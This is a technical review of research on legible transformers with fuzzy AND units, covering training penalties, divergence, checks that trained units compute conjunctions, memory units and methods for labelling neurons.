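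For example, early in training an operand might be 0.3 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The penalty pushes both values toward 0, the nearer end, so the operand stays alive only if the prediction loss pushes the 0.3 up more strongly than the penalty pushes it down. Otherwise the operand saturates near 0, where its gradient is too small to bring it back.

In the model where Oskin first saw this collapse, only 2% of feed-forward operands both varied with the input and stayed mostly near 0 or 1. The collapse also spread to the attention layers, where the share of such operands fell from 27% to 20%.

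### Where to apply a penalty

A penalty on a unit's output does little for its operands. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin compared several penalties on the feed-forward layers of models with a 25% fuzzy share:

| Penalty | Operand values within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | Operand values above 0.9 | Selective operands | Operands that barely vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.9% | 1% | 58% |
| Sparsity, on the units' outputs | 51% | 0.8% | 1% | 50% |
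| Sparsity and crispness, on the operands | 95% | 3.5% | 13% | 85% |
| Crispness only, on the operands | 91% | 32.7% | 25% | 70% |

The penalty on outputs had almost no effect on how crisp the operands were, because A·B can be small when only one operand is small. Applying the sparsity penalty to the operands themselves left few values clearly on, as it did in attention layers.

Oskin treats the share of values above 0.9 as a measure of how alive the operands are, but an operand stuck at 1 also raises it. In the last row, 70% of operands barely vary. The other 30% can't account for all of the 32.7% of values above 0.9, so some of those values must come from operands stuck at 1. If B is stuck at 1, A·B equals A and A·(1 − B) is always zero.

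Even the best of these settings left most operands nearly constant. The crispness penalty needs a counterweight.

### A floor on variance

Since a dead constant has no variance, Oskin's repair was the penalty on operands that vary too little:

floor penalty = λ × average over operands of max(0, 1 − variance/τ), with τ = 0.003

The variance penalty is λ for a constant operand, λ/2 for an operand with variance 0.0015, and zero for an operand with variance of at least 0.003. With both penalties, an operand goes unpenalized only if it is crisp and varies. Oskin notes that VICReg, a method for learning image representations, uses a term of the same shape to stop a network from giving every image the same representation.

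The floor can be applied to the feed-forward operands, the attention operands or both:

| Floor applied to | Selective feed-forward operands | Selective attention operands | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 20% | 23.2 |
| Feed-forward only | 23% | 34% | about 20.4 |
| Attention only | 8% | 49% | about 20.4 |
| Both | 25% | 45% | 20.1 |

Adding a floor to either kind of layer reversed most of the worsening in perplexity, but mainly revived the operands in that kind of layer. Perplexity can therefore be good while most of the operands in the other kind are dead. Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test, rose from 78.2% to 81.9% with floors on both kinds of layer.

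The floor repaired the damage from the crispness penalty, but the network still had a higher perplexity than an ordinary one. The GELU baseline in Oskin's earlier papers, which is the same size and also trained for one epoch, had a perplexity of 19.0. The baseline also did better on LAMBADA, with a perplexity of 109 against 144, but slightly worse on BLiMP (80.7%).

The floor has to act from the first step because its gradient passes through the sigmoid, which makes it tiny for an operand that has already died. Oskin set λ to 0.003 for both the crispness penalty and the floor, and found that a λ of 0.01 for the floor gave slightly worse predictions.

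The value of τ also limits how rare a feature can be. A feature in 1% of tokens is well above the floor, but even a perfectly crisp operand falls below it if it is on for less than about 0.3% of tokens. Even a good detector for a feature found in one token per thousand would incur two thirds of the full penalty. Detectors for such features require a lower τ.

### Counting selective operands

Oskin calls an operand selective if, on held-out text, more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. That variance threshold is also the floor's τ, so training directly rewards operands for meeting it. A higher count of selective operands therefore shows that the training term worked, but it is weaker evidence that a person will find the operands readable.

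The count can also swing by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Because the floor gives no reward for variance beyond 0.003, many operands settle just above it. Oskin reports that their average variance is only about three to five times the cutoff, so a small drift in variance across the whole model can move many operands across it. The average share of values near 0 or 1 is steadier, at about 90%. Oskin therefore reports selective counts only at the end of an epoch, together with this average.

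Sampling adds some noise for rare features. In the earlier study of attention, Oskin measured operands on about 25,000 tokens. An operand at the cutoff would be on for about 74 of them, and that count would typically vary by about 9 by chance.

An operand can also pass both tests without ever being clearly on. Suppose it is 0 on 60% of tokens and 0.12 on the rest. It counts as selective because most of its values are near 0 and its variance is 0.0035. But a reader would say its feature is always absent. A stricter test would also require some values above 0.9 and some below 0.1.

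### Letting each unit choose its mix

In the models where each unit could blend its fuzzy operation with a GELU, Oskin gave every unit a learned gate α between 0 and 1. For an AND unit, the output is

α·(a·b) + (1 − α)·GELU(x)

where x is the weighted sum behind the first operand. The gate costs one extra parameter per unit.

The GELU part can help the first operand learn. If x is 4 and α has its starting value of 0.9, the GELU part passes a gradient of about 0.1, compared with at most 0.016 from the fuzzy part. It helps much less when x is strongly negative, because GELU is also flat there, and it doesn't help the second operand at all.

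Oskin also added a penalty on the GELU part, equal to λ(1 − α) times the size of the unit's output weights. This weighting puts the most pressure on the units that write most and none on a unit that writes nothing. That conflicts with the stated reason for including the output weights, which is to prevent a dead unit from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

| Tax λ | Average α | Average α, weighted by output weights | Units with α above 0.9 | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
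|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0% | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.2% | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 9.2% | 23.7% | 80.8% |
| 0.01 rising to 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 80.9% |

With the rising tax, 78% of feed-forward operands and 50% of attention operands were selective, the highest shares in any of these models. Only 11% of feed-forward operands were dead constants.

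The high fuzzy share came mostly from the tax, since without it the gates drifted far from their fuzzy start. Oskin instead concludes that the model "wants the legible operators", because no unit became a pure GELU.

Oskin also says that crisp operators carry 87% of the computation that drives predictions. That overstates what the gate measures, because α is a mixing weight and GELU can produce much larger numbers than a product of sigmoids. Take a unit with α = 0.81 and x = 4, and suppose that nothing rescales the two parts:

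| Second operand | Fuzzy part | GELU part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (y = 4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.54 |
| Absent (y = −4) | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Although the unit is 81% fuzzy, losing the second operand only halves its output. At larger values of x, the GELU part would dominate. The selective count can't show this because it is calculated only from the operands.

### Can a layer be entirely fuzzy?

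Oskin's papers seem to disagree about whether models with more than a 50% fuzzy share can be trained. In the first paper, every such model diverged. The third, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, describes the models in its crispness and floor experiments as "fully-Boolean", and those models finished training. But according to its Appendix A, layers above roughly half fuzzy still diverge, and the paper's training methods "operate below that ceiling".

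The second paper, *Legible-by-Construction*, offers a way to reconcile them. There, Oskin reports that a fully fuzzy feed-forward layer diverged with both sparsity and crispness penalties but trained with crispness alone:

| Feed-forward layer | Penalties on its operands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All fuzzy | None | stopped at about step 16,000 |
| All fuzzy | Sparsity and crispness | diverged |
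| All fuzzy | Crispness only | finished |
| Every unit a blend of fuzzy and GELU | Crispness and variance floor | finished |

The "fully-Boolean" models in the third paper probably belong in the third row, some of them with a floor added. The label could instead mean only that both attention and feed-forward layers contain fuzzy units, with half of each feed-forward layer still reserved for GELU. But a model like that in the second paper, trained with the same crispness penalty, had a LAMBADA perplexity of 110 and 11% selective feed-forward operands, while the collapsed model in the third paper had a perplexity of 240 and 2% selective operands. The comparison isn't exact, because the second paper's layers also contained units that track features over earlier tokens.

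If this reading is right, Appendix A is wrong about those models. It doesn't fit the blended models well either, since their average fuzzy share reached 81%.

The result with the crispness penalty alone also weakens the saturation explanation for the original divergence. The penalty pushes operands into saturation, so if saturation were enough to make training diverge, that model should have diverged too.

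Some of the original divergences may have been false alarms. In the second paper, Oskin found that healthy models with crisp operands sometimes have brief spikes in perplexity when a few operands flip on an unusual batch. Between 1% and 2% of perplexity measurements were above 100, and some were near 6,000, while the running average stayed flat. The automatic stopping rule ended one attention model's run 96% of the way through training because of a single reading of 705. With a looser rule, the model finished training normally.

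The first paper's sweep used a strict rule of the same kind. If a healthy run exceeded 100 in 1% to 2% of its 250-step measurements, the rule would stop it, on average, between steps 27,000 and 40,000. The 90% and 95% runs stopped at about 24,000 and 32,000, which only suggests that these stops may have been false alarms, because the models in the sweep had no crispness penalty and may have had fewer spikes. Oskin says that several recorded failures were false alarms, but not whether any were from the sweep. The third paper still treats the limit as real.

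The sweep is therefore good evidence that training becomes less stable as the share of fuzzy units rises, but it doesn't show that a fully fuzzy layer can't train. Repeating the sweep with several seeds and a looser stopping rule would be an easy way to test whether it can.

### Choosing the settings in order

The first step is initialisation, because a unit that dies early is hard to revive. In the first paper, Oskin set the fuzzy units' output weights to zero, so the layer started as a slightly narrower GELU layer and training brought in the fuzzy units only where they were useful. Oskin also rescaled the fuzzy and GELU blocks to a similar magnitude, because bounded units otherwise need larger output weights, which weight decay penalises. The incoming weights should be small enough that operands start near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest.

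When the output weights start at zero, the prediction loss has little influence on the operands until those weights grow, so a crispness penalty could determine which way the operands move. The floor gives some protection. Phasing in the penalty, as Oskin did with the GELU tax, might also help, though these papers don't test it.

The next choice is how many units to keep ordinary. Making 25% of the units fuzzy is the safe option, with almost no loss in perplexity. For a higher share, learned gates look better than a fixed split, but the units are then only partly conjunctive. In attention layers, it seems best not to leave just a few unbounded heads among many bounded ones.

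Third, the evidence favours using a crispness penalty on the operands and a variance floor in every layer with bounded operands, but no sparsity penalty on conjunctions. The designer should choose τ based on the rarest feature worth detecting.

To monitor the loss during training, the first paper recommends watching the latest perplexity, which gives false alarms. The second recommends the average since the start of the epoch, which reacts slowly because, by step 136,000, the latest 250 steps make up less than 0.2% of it. An average over the last few thousand steps would largely smooth out single spikes and still show a lasting rise within a few thousand steps.

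The loss can't show whether the operands are alive, so it also helps to track each operand's mean and variance, separately for feed-forward and attention layers. When an operand has almost no variance, a mean near 0 or 1 indicates that it is a dead constant, and a mean near 0.5 indicates that it no longer contributes to its conjunction. If many operands in one layer begin to saturate while the ordinary units' writes grow, the attention failure suggests going back to an earlier checkpoint.

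## Checking that trained units still compute conjunctions

A unit with the formula A·B computes an AND only if training gives it suitable operands. The formula looks the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the architecture whether a unit still combines two features. This is what a fuzzy pair computes in different cases, if A is always 0 or 1:

| Operands after training | A·B | A·(1 − B) |
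|---|---|---|
| B is always 0.5 | A/2 | A/2 |
| B is always 1 | A | 0 |
| A is always 1 | B | 1 − B |
| B is 1 whenever A is 1 | A | 0 |
| B equals 1 − A | 0 | A |
| B is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 while A is 1 | A and B | A and not B |

Only the last row contains a conjunction. A researcher can test whether a trained unit belongs there by checking whether each operand varies, whether the second varies while the first is on, and whether the two carry different information. The researcher can also remove the units and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of ordinary units.

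Oskin's first language model, from June 2026, is the best documented test case. Its 12 layers have 4,608 fuzzy pairs in total.

### Each operand has to vary

Oskin concludes from the average operand values that only the first layer used two informative operands. In that layer, B averaged 0.484 instead of about 0.50, and A·B was much higher than in deeper layers.

These averages are weak evidence. If A and B are unrelated, or if one of them is constant, the average of A·B is the average of A times the average of B. In the first layer that gives 0.286 × 0.484 = 0.138, which is close to the measured 0.134, so the high product there could come entirely from A being on more often. If B is always 0.484, it is also no more informative than if it were always 0.5.

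Variance is a better measure. Oskin applied it to three later versions of the model, which also contain memory units (described below). In 43% to 49% of the fuzzy pairs in these versions, one operand had almost no variance, so those pairs effectively used only one operand.

The "selective" test in Oskin's later work also requires an operand to be crisp, but it still checks each operand separately. In the blended model, 78% of feed-forward operands were selective, so the share of pairs in which both were selective could be anywhere from 56% to 78%.

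### The second operand has to vary while the first is on

Suppose A detects plural verbs and B detects verbs. Both vary a lot over ordinary text, but B is on whenever A is on, so A·B equals A. To catch this, we have to check whether B varies on only the tokens where A fires.

Oskin ran this check when searching the June model for units a person could read as logic. A unit passed if A fired on a small share of tokens and B took both high and low values on those tokens. Fewer than ten units in the model passed, almost all in the first layer.

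A less strict version of the test scores how much B discriminates between the tokens on which A fires:

| Discrimination score of B | Units in the first layer | Units in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 221 | 5 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| All active units | 257 | 5 |

The few conjunctions are in the first layer, but even there 221 of the 257 active units were soft single-operand gates, and only eight scored above 0.10. The evidence on layer 6 is thin because only five of its units counted as active. If 14% of its units were conjunctive to some degree, as in the first layer, a sample of five would contain none about half the time.

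Units that come to depend on only one input also occur in logic-gate networks, where each unit learns one of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. Four of these functions are ANDs (with each input either negated or not), and another four are "pass-throughs", which forward one input, possibly negated, and ignore the other. Conjunctions are easy to count after training, because each unit is then rounded to its most likely function. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which starting the units as pass-throughs stabilised training and left fewer non-trivial gates in the simplified circuit. *Mind the Gap* (2025) suggests that units in the standard version have trouble converging on one function, except in the final layers.

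The results are more encouraging for a newer language model in which every feed-forward unit is fuzzy. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained it with eight random seeds, and all eight runs converged, which shows that a fully fuzzy layer can train. The training used an extra loss term that pushes the contents of the first six layers to stay at right angles to the final prediction and those of the last six to point toward it. Oskin didn't train the same model without this term, so the evidence that it is necessary comes from the failures of earlier models.

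For each unit in the newer model, Oskin took the 40 tokens that drive A most strongly and split them by whether B was high or low. The embeddings of the tokens within each part were 31% more similar to one another than those in the unsplit list. Random splits of the same sizes made almost no difference. So B tracks some real difference among the tokens on which A fires. The test doesn't establish that B is crisp, because if "high" and "low" are relative, a B that ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55 could produce the same split.

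### The operands have to carry different information

Two soft operands can both vary and still be copies of each other. If B equals A, then A·B is A², which is just a steeper response to the same feature. For example, A values of 0.6 and 0.9 give outputs of 0.36 and 0.81. Because B varies while A is on, this unit would pass a loose version of the previous check.

In the three models with memory units, Oskin called a pair redundant if its operands were more strongly correlated than 99% of comparison pairs, whose operands came from different units. Only 1% to 3% of pairs were redundant. Just over half had two operands that varied without duplicating each other, and the rest had a nearly constant operand.

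Duplication therefore seems to be rare, but the "independent" half of the pairs are not necessarily all conjunctions. As Oskin notes, an operand that wavers slightly around 0.5 counts as independent. If the test looks only for positive correlations, as its description suggests, it would also pass a pair in which B is always the opposite of A. Such a pair computes nothing beyond A, as the fifth row of the first table shows.

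Another option is to compare the weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts the gated units of ordinary language models into six classes, by whether their gate, input and output weight vectors lie along the same line or at right angles. A similar comparison on a fuzzy pair would reveal near-duplicate operands without running any text through the model. But it can't prove that operands are distinct, because two directions at right angles can still carry features that occur together, like "dog" and "Labrador".

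### Removing the units

A network might not depend on a unit that passes all of these checks. To measure dependence, Oskin set the output weights of fuzzy units to zero and recorded the rise in loss, in nats. As a control, Oskin removed the same number of randomly chosen GELU units from each layer:

| Units removed | Step 50,000 | Step 100,000 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy units, all layers | 3.20 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
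| Equally many GELU units, all layers | 1.11 | 1.62 | 4.63 |
| Fuzzy units, first layer only | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.23 |

Removing fuzzy units raised the loss more as training went on (first row), but the effect of removing GELU units, the control, grew even faster. The extra loss from removing fuzzy units rather than GELU units therefore shrank from 2.09 nats to 0.53. Most of the growth probably reflects parts of the network adapting to one another during training. Without the control, the first row would suggest that the model came to depend increasingly on its fuzzy units.

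Removing the first layer's fuzzy block raises the loss by 2.23 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about nine, while removing the block from any single deeper layer raises perplexity by only one to six points. Oskin calls the first layer's block the most important feed-forward component in the network and links this to its two-operand logic.

I don't think the 2.23 nats tells us much about conjunctions. Oskin didn't remove the same number of GELU units from the first layer alone, and doing so might raise the loss just as much. The comparison would also have to account for how much each group of units contributes to the layer's output. The fuzzy block has a quarter of the first layer's hidden units but contributes 42% of its output, and an equal number of GELU units would probably contribute less.

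The larger problem is that removing a fuzzy pair removes the plain feature A as well as the conjunction. As shown earlier, a pair whose units write the patterns r and s contributes s·A + (r − s)·A·B, so zeroing both patterns deletes both terms. Since most active pairs in the first layer were single-operand gates, much of the damage could come from losing the s·A term.

A better test would keep A and replace B with its average over the tokens where A is on. Any rise in loss would then come from losing the information in B. The test would also expose pairs with r = s, in which B has no effect. Oskin ran a similar test on the unit that separates function words from content words, and flipping its B operand changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But testing one unit reveals little, as explained below, so the test needs to cover a whole layer at once.

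Oskin disabled one operand in units whose weights were set by hand. He tried to make a unit in the newer model promote a chosen word when token A was the current token and token C had occurred in the previous 48 tokens. An attention head carried the information about C forward. An attempt passed if the word reached the top ten predictions when both conditions held but not otherwise, and if the edit raised the model's loss by less than 10%.

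| How the unit combines the two conditions | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy unit with both operands | 31 of 90 |
| Fuzzy unit with one operand held open | 8 of 90 |
| Both conditions in one weighted sum, same model | 18 of 90 |
| Both conditions in one weighted sum, GELU model | 28 of 90 |

With one operand held open, the unit promoted its word wherever C had occurred, whether or not A was the current token, so the second operand was needed to make the output depend on A. But a GELU unit with a suitable threshold did about as well as the fuzzy unit overall, and when A was the current token, it was much better at separating cases where C had occurred from cases where it hadn't. So an AND formula isn't necessary for computing an AND, either. The experiment shows what these units can do with chosen weights, which may differ from what they learn to do in training.

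### One unit or a whole direction

The function-word unit hardly matters on its own, but the direction it shares with other units matters 148 times as much as a random direction. A simple example shows how both can be true.

Suppose 50 units each write 0.1 of a pattern d, so that the layer writes 5.0 in total. Removing one unit leaves 4.9, and later layers receive nearly the same signal. To remove the direction instead, we subtract from the layer's output o everything that lies along d:

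o − (o·d)d

(Here d has length 1.) The signal drops from 5.0 to zero, no matter how many units contributed to it.

The harm can differ by much more than the signal, which differs by a factor of 50. Training has already adjusted each unit's output weights, so a small change in either direction barely affects the loss. Near such an optimum, harm grows roughly with the square of the change, so removing one fiftieth of the signal would do about 1/2,500 of the harm of removing all of it.

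The same redundancy appears across layers. When Oskin removed the fuzzy blocks one layer at a time, the increases in loss added up to about 3.5 nats. Removing them all together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, because no block was left to compensate for the others.

Oskin repeated the direction test for a feature that marks sentence boundaries. Removing its direction did 228 times as much harm as removing a random one, and 442 times as much after a second pass through the data. The harm was 4.2 times greater at the positions where the feature applies, compared with 1.6 times for function words.

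Some of this contrast may come from the control. A random direction in 768 dimensions usually carries a very small share of what a layer writes. If Oskin matched only the lengths of the direction vectors, the ratios partly reflect how much the layer writes along the named directions. A stricter control would remove a direction that carries as much of the output as the named direction does.

Removing a direction also erases what the GELU units write along it, so the test provides evidence that the network uses the feature, but not that AND units compute it. To test whether AND units compute it, we could find all the fuzzy pairs that write along the direction and hold all their second operands constant at the same time.

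### Erosion in language, hardening on parity

During language training, the average of A·B in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.150, 0.134, 0.111, 0.096 and finally 0.087 over two passes through the data. Oskin interprets this as erosion, with the units gradually becoming single-operand gates because predicting text rarely rewards products.

That may be right, but the average product could also fall because the units are becoming more selective. Two useless operands that are both stuck at 0.44 have an average product of 0.19, while two perfect, unrelated detectors that each fire on 10% of tokens have an average product of only 0.01. Counting how many pairs pass the check on B at each checkpoint would show whether the units are eroding or improving.

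Oskin counted the units doing two-operand logic in 15 networks trained on parity, with five seeds each for strings of 7, 8 and 9 bits. Networks often learn this task suddenly after a long period of little progress, a pattern known as grokking. Oskin aligned the runs at the jump in accuracy. Before the jump, 0.6% of units were doing two-operand logic, and at the jump the share rose to 47.5%.

This is much better evidence than the language result, since it covers many runs and measures the units more directly. The fuzzy pair can therefore learn conjunctions from ordinary training when the task requires them, so their shortage in the language model isn't simply a defect of the formula. But the timing alone doesn't establish that the conjunctions caused the jump.

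Oskin concludes that a network keeps the logic that its task rewards. Work on ordinary networks supports the idea that the task matters. This work uses the AND effects described earlier, which measure how parts of an input jointly change the output. The order of an effect is the number of parts involved. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) reports that untrained networks start with mostly medium-order effects, which can be regarded as random patterns. Training first removes the medium- and high-order effects, then gradually adds effects of increasing order. An early fall in AND activity could therefore come from removing random patterns, although this wouldn't easily explain why Oskin's average kept falling through the second pass.

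In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), effects of increasing order appear when the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen, which is a sign of overfitting. But a network needs high-order effects to compute parity, because no smaller subset of the bits carries any information about the answer. More conjunctions, or longer ones, therefore do not necessarily indicate better learning.

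### What the fuzzy units cost in language quality

After one pass through the data, the June model had a perplexity of 19.11, against 19.00 for the GELU baseline. Oskin later trained the baseline with eight seeds. The five runs that converged ranged from 19.00 to 19.65, so the gap of 0.11 is well within the variation between runs. The other three ended between 21.6 and 39.5, so the earlier half-fuzzy model's perplexity of 21.6, which came from a single run, could also have been due to an unlucky seed.

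The June fuzzy model scored lower than the baseline on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, with 0.788 against 0.807. The baseline scored higher on 36 of the 67 subtasks, the fuzzy model scored higher on 22, and they tied on nine. The fuzzy model's accuracy was 31 and 25 percentage points lower on two tests of where a sentence allows words to be moved, and 10 to 13 points lower on quantifiers. But it was 23 points higher on one test of words like "ever", which need a word such as "only" or "not" earlier in the sentence. Such large differences in both directions suggest that subtask scores from single runs are noisy, though the overall gap persisted through a second pass.

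Oskin attributes the deficit to capacity, since each fuzzy pair provides only one plain feature. Each layer of the June model therefore has 2,304 + 384 = 2,688 plain features, an eighth fewer than the baseline's 3,072. If this is right, a GELU model with 2,688 units per layer should have a similar grammar deficit, which would be easy to test.

The newer, fully fuzzy model makes a severe shortage less likely, at least for perplexity. It has only 1,536 plain features per layer, yet its eight runs had perplexities from 19.23 to 19.43, within the baseline's range. But its extra loss term complicates the comparison, and perplexity can hide a weakness in grammar, as it did in the June model.

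### Units that remember earlier tokens

Oskin has a second explanation for the grammar deficit. A fuzzy pair combines features at one position, while many grammatical rules depend on whether something occurred earlier. For example, "than" is more likely after a comparative. This can't by itself explain why the fuzzy model did worse than the baseline, because GELU units also use features from only one position, and attention gives both models information from earlier positions. Still, a feed-forward unit with its own memory might make up for what the fuzzy units lack.

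Each memory unit computes a single bounded value Mₜ, the degree to which its feature is present at token t. It then updates two running records:

Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γ·Eₜ₋₁)

Pₜ = (1 − λ)·Mₜ + λ·Pₜ₋₁

E records whether the feature occurred recently, and P records how common it has been recently. The numbers γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and training sets them separately for each unit. Higher values mean slower forgetting. If a feature appears once with M = 0.95 and then stays absent, E fades like this:

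| Tokens since the feature | E with γ = 0.99 | E with γ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The units started with γ and λ near 0.99, a half-life of about 69 tokens. Training cut the median half-life of E to 1.52 tokens, and 88.5% of the units ended with half-lives below two tokens. The slowest-decaying unit had γ = 0.963, a half-life of about 18 tokens.

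Oskin trained three versions of the memory model, one without forgetting, one with learned forgetting, and one that also learned a volume control for each layer's memory units. BLiMP scores rose with each addition:

| Model | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GELU baseline | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| Fuzzy pairs, no memory | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| Memory without forgetting | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Memory with learned forgetting | 0.800 | 0.800 |
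| Learned forgetting and volume control | 0.810 | 0.810 |

The last version caught up with the baseline after one pass and had closed about 60% of the gap after two. The versions ranked in the same order both times, which makes chance less likely, but the second scores come from the same runs trained for longer. Oskin hasn't yet checked whether the gains are on the subtasks that the fuzzy model had lost. A GELU model with the same memory units would be a useful control, since extra memory might help any model of this size.

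Oskin reports that memory also moved AND activity into deeper layers. In the version with volume controls, the average of A·B fell from 0.059 to 0.037 in layer 0 between step 50,000 and the end of the first pass. It rose from 0.008 to 0.014 in layer 8 and from 0.011 to 0.018 in layer 9.

The evidence for a real shift is weak. Layer 8 of the model without memory had an average of 0.025, which is higher than both reported measurements of that layer in the memory model. The operands also became less crisp over the same period, with the standard deviation of B falling from 0.26 to 0.20 and the share of crisp values falling from 53% to 48%. An increase in A·B could again just mean that A was on more often.

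The memory units themselves are easier to interpret. In layer 9, Oskin found four kinds that appeared in both models with learned forgetting:

| Fires on | Promotes | Example value of M |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives, such as "more" and "rather" | "than" | 0.95 on "rather" |
| Passive participles, such as "made" | "by" | 0.72 on "made" |
| Verbs of motion or change, such as "turning" | "into" | 0.84 on "turning" |
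| "Neither" and "either" | "nor" and "or" | 0.57 on "neither" |

The comparative unit promotes "than" but fires on "more" and "less", where its average M is 0.55 to 0.64, compared with only 0.05 on "than". Looking only at the unit's output would therefore give the wrong idea of what it detects.

A language model predicts each word from the position before it, so the unit needs memory less often than implied by Oskin's argument that the learned half-life matches the distance between the two words. In "rather than", the model predicts "than" while processing "rather", when M is already high, so the unit needs no memory. In "turning them into", the model predicts "into" at "them", one token after "turning", so the unit needs memory for one step.

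Each of these units tracks a single feature and doesn't check whether "than" or "into" would fit at the current position, so none of them computes a conjunction. They are good evidence that a bounded value with a short memory can be readable, but they don't help show that the fuzzy pairs compute ANDs.

Oskin also estimates that only about 2% of the model's parameters belong to parts that a person could name, or about 4% excluding the GELU units. Oskin treats this estimate as a lower bound. It depends mostly on whether a unit's output points clearly toward particular words, and doesn't test what the unit does in the network. Nameable feed-forward units are concentrated near the output. In the last layer, 25.6% of the fuzzy and memory units combined could be named, and 62.5% of the memory units alone.

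## Naming what the units detect and testing the names

A reader can know that a unit computes A·B without knowing what A and B detect. Either operand may also be polysemantic, which is easy to miss. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examines a unit in the language model GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to detect only one thing. The texts that activated it fell into several groups, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

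A full description also has to cover how the unit affects the model's predictions, which can differ from what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A fuzzy pair has two operands and two output patterns, so it needs four descriptions.

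### Names from the strongest examples

The most common way to name what a unit detects is to run the network over a large body of text, record the unit's value at every token, and collect the passages with the highest values. A person or a language model then describes what those passages have in common. For a conjunctive unit, a researcher can do this separately for A and B.

This method needs a small change for crisp operands. If an operand is on for 10% of a million tokens, about 100,000 of its values are close to 1, and the top 20 may exceed the rest only in the third decimal place, so it makes more sense to sample at random from all the tokens where the operand is clearly on.

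PRISM also samples broadly, but to find several meanings for each unit. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. To score a label, it generates text that fits the label and computes the AUC, which is the chance that the unit responds more strongly to such a text than to a control text. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a unit's five labels scored 0.85 on average, while an earlier method that gives each unit one label scored 0.64.

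Picking the best of five makes that comparison unfair. When the researchers gave units labels that belonged to other units, the best of five still scored 0.65, the same as the average for a unit's own five labels. The increase from 0.65 to 0.85 is good evidence that at least one label usually fits, but not that all five do.

Labels can also be more precise than ordinary sentences. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for writing labels, with symbols for an exact string, any form of a word, or any word from a category. A label can list alternatives or restrict a match to a context. For example, a label for colour words in a political context matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". This notation suits conjunctive units well because a context restriction is a kind of AND, and a list of alternatives is an OR.

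Boggust and colleagues tested the labeling method on features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from two language models, not on individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. The median label was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use free text, and the labels were about as accurate.

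### Names from what a unit writes

The second method needs no text. At the end of a language model, a fixed matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a unit's output pattern by the same matrix gives the tokens whose scores the unit raises or lowers most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pass the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model, which writes the description.

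This calculation ignores whatever later layers do with the unit's output. To include those effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also held a feature at a high value on 32 random passages and recorded which scores changed most.

They used two tests to compare these methods with the strongest examples:

- **Input test.** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate it more on average. A meaningless label would pass about half the time.
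- **Output test.** The model generates text three times, each time with a different feature amplified. A judge reads the label and picks the text that matches it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

In the feed-forward units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of labels based on the strongest examples passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of labels based on the vocabulary. The vocabulary labels did better on the output test, and combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. A label based only on a unit's inputs is therefore a poor guide to the effect of switching the unit off or forcing it on.

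### Searching for a logical label

A third approach looks for the formula that best matches when a unit fires. Network Dissection, from 2017, assigned each unit in an image network a single concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas extended this to combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe the procedure:

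1. Take a set of images in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to each concept, such as "cat" or "white".
2. Mark the places where the unit fires, usually the top 0.5% of its activations.
3. For each candidate formula, mark the places where the formula is true.
4. Choose the formula with the highest overlap score, known as intersection over union (IoU).

IoU = places where the unit fires and the formula is true / places where either holds

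For an invented example, suppose a unit fires in 100 places. Of these, 45 are on white cats, 45 are on white cars and 10 are on something else. The images contain 100 cat places (50 of them white), 200 car places (60 of them white) and 900 white places in total:

| Label | Places where it is true | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 900 | 90 | 0.10 |
| car | 200 | 45 | 0.18 |
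| cat | 100 | 45 | 0.29 |
| cat OR car | 300 | 90 | 0.29 |
| cat AND white | 50 | 45 | 0.43 |
| (cat OR car) AND white | 110 | 90 | 0.75 |

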